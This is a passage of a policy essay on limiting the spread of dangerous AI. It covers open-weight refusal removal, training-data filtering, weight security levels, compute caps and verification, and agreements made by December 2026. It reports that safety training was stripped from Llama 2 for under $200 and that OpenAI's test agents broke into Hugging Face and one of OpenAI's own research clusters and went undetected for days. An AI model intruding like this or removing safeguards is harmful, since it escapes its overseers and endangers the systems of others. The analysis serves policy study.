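The refusals are also cheap to remove. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers stripped the safety training from a 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2 for under $200 of computing. Some developers release models that refuse little to begin with. The safety organisation SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks it was given, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test.

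A developer that tests a model before publishing its weights has tested only one version. Other people will retrain it, merge it with other models and connect it to tools, and nobody is required to test the results. Better agent software or more inference compute can also make old weights more capable than they were at release. The developer has to decide once, using current tests, whether to release a model that people may use and modify for years.

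Filtering the training data is the most promising way to make some protection last. If a model never learned how to grow a dangerous virus, removing its refusals won't reveal the method. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights on data without documents that could help someone make a biological weapon. These models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects, and they resisted attempts to teach them the missing material with up to 300 million tokens of further training.

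By the usual formula, that much training takes about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, or roughly nine hours on a single H100 at 40 per cent of its peak speed. A patient group could do much more training if it had the documents. O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information it was given, for example through a search tool. Filtering should therefore hinder a beginner with a downloaded model more than it hinders a trained biologist with access to a library.

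Removing dangerous material from training data probably won't work as well for hacking as for biology. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's skill at finding flaws to its general ability to understand and change complex software. A developer can remove articles about smallpox and still have a useful model, but a model without that general ability would be a poor programmer.

### Keeping the weights from thieves

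Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, so anyone who stole the weights of the public version would also have the restricted one. The classifiers, identity checks and records would stay on Anthropic's servers.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known scale for protection against model theft. It defines five security levels, each by the strongest attacker it should usually stop.

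| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's routine operation | A hundred experts, a year, up to $10 million |
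| 5 | A top state's highest-priority operation | A thousand experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

The budgets grow very quickly with each level, and the measures become more inconvenient. At the lower levels, a company needs good ordinary security, such as prompt updates and strong passwords. At higher levels, it has to cut the number of people and programs that can reach the weights, watch its own employees and guard against tampering with the hardware it buys. Researchers dislike many of these measures because they slow down experiments. Nevo and colleagues thought the fifth level was out of reach in 2024 and that reaching it would take years of work and help from national security agencies.

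Developers can fairly cheaply limit how fast data leaves the computers that hold the weights. Cutting the speed from one gigabit per second to 10 megabits per second would stretch the theft of a terabyte of weights from about two hours to more than nine days, giving the security team more time to notice. The limit causes little trouble for customers because the text of an answer is tiny compared with the weights.

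Developers say less about which level of security they have reached. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a standard, close to RAND's third level, meant to stop criminal groups and most other attackers. It did not cover the most sophisticated state attackers or some insiders who already had access to the systems that handle weights. The contractor in the Heron story could have been one of those insiders. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 recommended the second level for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or hacking, the third for models that greatly speed up AI research, and the fourth for models that could automate it. These recommendations were for future models and did not show what level of security Google had achieved.

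Both documents are old for this field. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said they had tightened security around their most capable models, but they didn't say which RAND level they had reached. The July break-in is a reason for doubt. OpenAI's own agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters, and the company took days to find them. A foreign intelligence service would have more people, more patience and a strong interest in avoiding detection.

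Even if a model's weights were perfectly secure, a rival could still train its own model on the first model's answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic's filters divert requests that look like part of a distillation attempt, and since September new customers have been unable to use one publicly documented technique for extracting Claude's reasoning.

### Hugging Face under attack

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the site's investigators first tried to analyse the records of the attack with closed frontier models. This meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands and pieces of malicious code, which the providers' filters blocked. Hugging Face complained in its disclosure, quoted in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026), that the filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from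 an attacker". The investigators then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and used it to analyse the attack.

OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on the attacking models for its test, so for a time the attackers had fewer restrictions than the defenders. Willison thinks such restrictions may be making people less safe. He couldn't get Fable 5 to proofread his article about the incident, because its filters rerouted the request to a weaker model. Sherman adds that a ban on Chinese models, which some people in Washington favour, would have taken away the tool that worked.

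Filters on closed models do hinder defenders, but this case doesn't show that developers should remove them. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the frontier at hacking, and that was good enough for reading logs. Developers could let more people use somewhat weaker models for defensive analysis while vetting anyone who wants the strongest ones. OpenAI now lists malware analysis and incident response among the uses of Daybreak Blue. But the company reviews each application, and Hugging Face's intruders did much of their damage over a weekend. A hospital that had never heard of the programme would have no access when it needed help, so approval has to come before an attack or within hours of one.

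Defenders also benefited here from the open release of GLM-5.2, but the release will help attackers too for as long as the files exist. Both effects are hard to measure. A company that uses the model to fend off an intruder may say so publicly, as Hugging Face did, while a gang that uses it to break in has good reason to keep quiet.

### Findings instead of models

By December 2026 developers also had discoveries to guard. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a confusing week of warnings about encryption, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. On Monday, Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. Independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. On Wednesday, the US National Security Agency urged everybody to move to those newer standards faster, citing private disclosures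 from AI companies. Another official statement the same day said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", and Bitcoin fell sharply.

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the newer standards. The companies told the government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They are also adding safeguards so that their models, including internal ones, won't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

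A finding is much harder to guard than a model. Limits on outgoing data can slow the theft of a terabyte of weights, but a mathematical idea may fit in an e-mail or somebody's memory, and using it may take far less hardware than a frontier model needs. The announcement also helps rivals a little, because they learn that there is something to find. The companies still had good reason to make it, since few organisations would replace their encryption early without being told why.

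Secrecy can therefore only give organisations more time to switch. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned, and many smaller organisations will take longer. The switch also can't protect messages that a spy agency has already intercepted and stored and later learns to read.

The arrangement leaves knowledge of the weaknesses with two companies and the US government. The NSA protects American communications but also intercepts other people's, so it could exploit weaknesses that others haven't fixed. The government helped decide what to disclose and when. Its public call for a faster switch suggests that it put defence first in this case, although outsiders can't check what it does with the details in the meantime. Since two companies found such weaknesses separately, a laboratory in another country could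 find them too and might tell nobody.

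## Could countries jointly stop dangerous systems from being built or spread?

A company can guard its own models, and a government can regulate developers on its territory, but neither can stop a laboratory abroad from building something just as dangerous. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped too, developers elsewhere would probably need a couple of years to catch up. To gain more time, rival countries would have to agree on what to prevent and find ways to check on one another.

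### Rivals who threaten sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, expect the United States and China to keep competing and doubt that voluntary pauses could change this. They argue that even rivals share an interest in keeping powerful AI from terrorists and small pariah states. For example, a terrorist could use a stolen American model to attack Shanghai as easily as Chicago.

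One nonproliferation plan borrows from controls on weapons of mass destruction. Governments would track high-end chips, as they do fissile material, and stop smugglers. Developers would protect model weights from theft and add safeguards that detect malicious use, much as DNA suppliers can screen orders for known pathogens. Each country could do most of this at home, without a treaty or foreign inspectors.

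Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence to restrain the great powers themselves. A state that rushes to build superintelligence may lose control of it, which would endanger every other state, or keep control and be able to dominate the others. Rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project by secretly corrupting a training run, attacking the data centre's computers or, in the extreme, bombing the data centre. The expectation of sabotage should deter governments from trying. Hendrycks and colleagues call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

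Nuclear deterrence mainly discourages the use of a finished weapon, and a missile launch is hard to mistake for anything else. A bid for superintelligence may look like ordinary commercial training until very late. If a government watched 20 large foreign projects and had a 2 per cent chance each year of mistaking each one for a bid for dominance, it would have a 33 per cent chance of at least one false alarm a year. To lower the risk of war, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to announce in advance how they would escalate, open their data centres to some scrutiny and build them far from cities. But a state that fears sabotage also has a reason to hide its data centres.

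The threat of sabotage is even less effective against an accidental loss of control. OpenAI took days to find its own agents in its research cluster in July 2026, so a foreign intelligence service could easily have missed them.

### A verified cap on training

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want to stop the race altogether. Their draft agreement would begin with the United States and China, which would run it through an executive council and press other countries to join. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

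This is a very low cap. Grok-3 used about 460 times as much compute, and even the open-weight Qwen3-235B used nearly five times as much. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as those in self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute.

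Owners would have to move any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored site. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and five years to perform 10^24. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory and search for those already sold. Even if inspectors accounted for 99.9 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, the missing 20,000 could complete a prohibited run of 10^24 FLOP in a day and a half.

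The agreement also restricts research, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea. If training methods became three times as efficient each year for five years, 16 chips could train the equivalent of today's 10^24-FLOP model in about a week. The authorities would then have to monitor smaller and smaller machines, and eventually home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

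Inspectors would interview researchers and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Members would first punish violations with sanctions and could then disrupt a project by other means, so this design may also lead to sabotage.

A halt could last decades. Countries would forgo useful AI, investors would lose a great deal of money, and the United States would give up its lead. Tracking chips and researchers would also give governments powers they could abuse. Scher and colleagues reply that without an agreement, one to ten people might control a superintelligence. They concede that the political will for their plan does not exist and propose working toward the plan in stages, starting with transparency between governments.

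### What inspectors would have to check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, adapt a framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Inspectors would have to confirm four things:

- The developer produced its declared models and outputs in the way it claims.
- Those models have the properties the rules require, such as a passing score on a safety test.
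- The declared work accounts for everything the known data centres did.
- Nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips.

Anyone trying to cheat would choose whichever of these is easiest to fake, so a regime is only as good as its weakest check. Baker and colleagues therefore want several independent kinds of evidence for each.

| Method | How it could expose a violation | Readiness |
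|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip keeps a protected log of its work | Basic features are common, but a determined state could probably get round them |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides copy the traffic between chips, and analysts compare it with the declared work | Needs new devices and software |
| Power meters and other sensors | The chips turn out to have done more work than their owner declared | Needs new sensors and unsolved methods of analysis |
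| Whistleblowers | An employee reports the violation | Available now, but depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Employees contradict the records or one another | Available now, but good liars may pass |
| National intelligence | Spies or intercepted messages reveal a hidden site | Already in use, but outsiders can't easily check the findings |

Inspectors also have to do this without learning trade or military secrets. In one method, a developer saves its model at regular points during training, and inspectors pick random stretches of the training and repeat them on a small cluster that both sides have physically secured. If the developer had falsified a tenth of the stretches, 30 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of them. But the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips, and a cheating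 developer might design data that passes the test.

Measurement errors matter more when the cap is low. Suppose power meters can estimate the work of a 10,000-chip data centre to within 5 per cent. The owner could hide the work of 500 chips in that margin, and those chips could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 58 days. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take them 16 years. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for projects that use thousands of chips for months, so their findings support a high cap much more than the low cap Scher and colleagues want.

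The technical methods are far less mature than the human ones. Cloud companies' billing records and coarse monitoring of a site's electricity use are available today. Nvidia's H100 has counters that record its operations, but engineers designed them for debugging, and an owner may be able to alter them. Ansari found no working prototype of a secure meter built into a chip, and cites an estimate that developing one would take 18 months to four years and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have it.

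Security measures for AI hardware could aim to reveal tampering rather than make it impossible. Ansari recommends this approach, which nuclear inspectors follow when they use seals that show if someone has interfered with them. The parties would have to treat a broken seal, or a refusal to admit inspectors, as a violation in itself.

### Is a chip like uranium?

From the start, proposals of this kind have borrowed from arms control. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft, took principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips with uranium, because both are scarce inputs that states can track. The comparison works well for new chips, because only a handful of factories make them. Arms control inspections are also a useful model. In the START treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted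 intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

The comparison no longer holds once a model exists, because anyone who has the weights can copy them, which is impossible with enriched uranium.

AI chips also have far more everyday uses than weapons-grade uranium. The same chips can switch from translating documents to training a prohibited model within a day, so inspectors have to know what a chip is doing as well as where it is. A government that shut down suspect chips would interrupt the hospitals and businesses that use them.

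The biggest difference between controlling AI and controlling nuclear weapons may be that training an AI system to a given level of ability takes less compute over time, perhaps a third as much each year. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for a bomb. If that amount also fell to a third each year, it would be about 300 grams after four years, and inspectors would need a very different system.

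Governments also agreed that nuclear weapons were dangerous, because they had seen two cities destroyed. No comparable event has led them to agree about the dangers of AI. Baker and colleagues think an AI-enabled terrorist attack or a near miss could quickly change governments' views, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did for nuclear weapons.

### How governments could lose the option

Governments that don't want a halt now might want one later. Barnett, who also helped to write the draft agreement, examines what could make a halt infeasible by then. Smuggling and ordinary sales could spread chips too widely for anyone to find them all. States that expect a ban could stockpile chips in advance or refuse to open military data centres. Better methods could let developers train dangerous models with less compute than any workable threshold, or across many small sites. Companies and the public could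 also become so dependent on AI that no government would dare to restrain it.

Barnett considers five developments almost impossible to reverse. Two are continued progress in algorithms and new approaches that need much less training compute, since nobody can make researchers forget a published method. The other three are training a catastrophically dangerous model, releasing one, and releasing a model that can survive on its own. His definition of "catastrophically dangerous" includes models that could greatly speed up the creation of a more harmful successor.

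Barnett thinks governments could reverse several of the political obstacles more easily than the technical ones, including companies' influence and states' refusal to accept inspections. He places scattered hardware between the two groups. These ratings are one researcher's judgements, and he admits that nobody knows exactly where the points of no return are. If the ratings are right, waiting for better politics is risky, because the technical obstacles may become permanent in the meantime.

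Training a dangerous model is hard to undo because nobody can prove they have deleted it. Inspectors could watch a government wipe every disk in a data centre and still not know whether someone had made another copy. Training puts copies on many chips and saves earlier versions of the model. Even a perfect log of file transfers might not show that someone had reconstructed the weights from physical traces such as a chip's power use. The developer could do this more easily than any outsider because it has the hardware.

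Rivals would then have to monitor every cluster that could run the model, which may need only a few chips. The draft agreement leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, so it would need much stricter limits if such a model already existed. The models that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees consider too unsafe to release may already be close to that point. If so, a cap on training would still prevent stronger successors but would no longer be enough by itself.

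### Adapting to the spread of AI

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in 2025 that nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse, and that societies should use the time before dangerous abilities spread to adapt to them. The falling cost of AI is a strong reason to agree. As a given ability gets cheaper, a government trying to keep it out of everyone's hands must watch more people and smaller computers each year, and will probably fail anyway. Adaptation, such as replacing a hospital's vulnerable software, makes the hospital safer no matter who has the model.

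Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, may stay much cheaper than any defence. Even where defenders can eventually win, attackers may have the advantage until every important system is secure. Controls that slowed the spread of dangerous models could therefore help societies adapt, even if the controls later failed.

Adaptation works much less well against misalignment than against misuse. Secure software and screened DNA orders would hinder a misaligned system as well as a criminal, but the system would still be running at its developer, where it might be helping to write the defences. It could also look for a weakness that nobody had prepared for. People who worry mainly about misuse can reasonably focus on adaptation, but anyone who expects an AI takeover needs a way to stop training or control the system.

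### What governments had agreed by December 2026

The United States and China have agreed on little that either could enforce. In September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). At the same summit, Xi called for safeguards while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). After the two met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

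The Paris Call of 9 November is more detailed but has fewer powerful supporters. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Government.nl's version, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine companies and nine governments, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta.

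Developers that signed the declaration promise to keep the ability to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. This could help against a misaligned model but not against a stolen copy. They also promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them a lot of room to refuse. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, and all the signatories support sharing information about serious incidents. The declaration has no deadlines, penalties or common limit on risk. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak.

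Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that the next day he asked the Security Council for common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify their risks. Guterres cannot impose such a framework. Participants in Barbados also proposed shared regional pools of chips for poorer countries. These pools would give more countries access to compute, but inspectors could watch a few shared centres more easily than thousands of private clusters.

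Britain's Manchester Compact, an international agreement on AI, is still only a proposal. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims: humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts can check their work, and AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 to agree to it during Britain's presidency in 2027. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) describes support from the United States and China, both G20 members, as essential. Britain is putting this agreement ahead of its own AI law (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)), so if the talks stall, domestic rules may be delayed too.

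None of these statements requires a country to limit training, declare its chips or admit an inspector. The binding duties on developers and chip sellers come from laws such as New York's RAISE Act and the American export controls. The EU's AI Act is the closest of these laws to a joint rule because it applies in 27 countries. It requires developers to test models and reduce risks, but it does not cap training.

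The new US–China channel could be useful even before either side is ready for a treaty. Barnett suggests that governments start by exchanging the locations of their major data centres and information about their most capable internal models. Each could check the locations against its own satellite images, and neither would have to give up any computing power.
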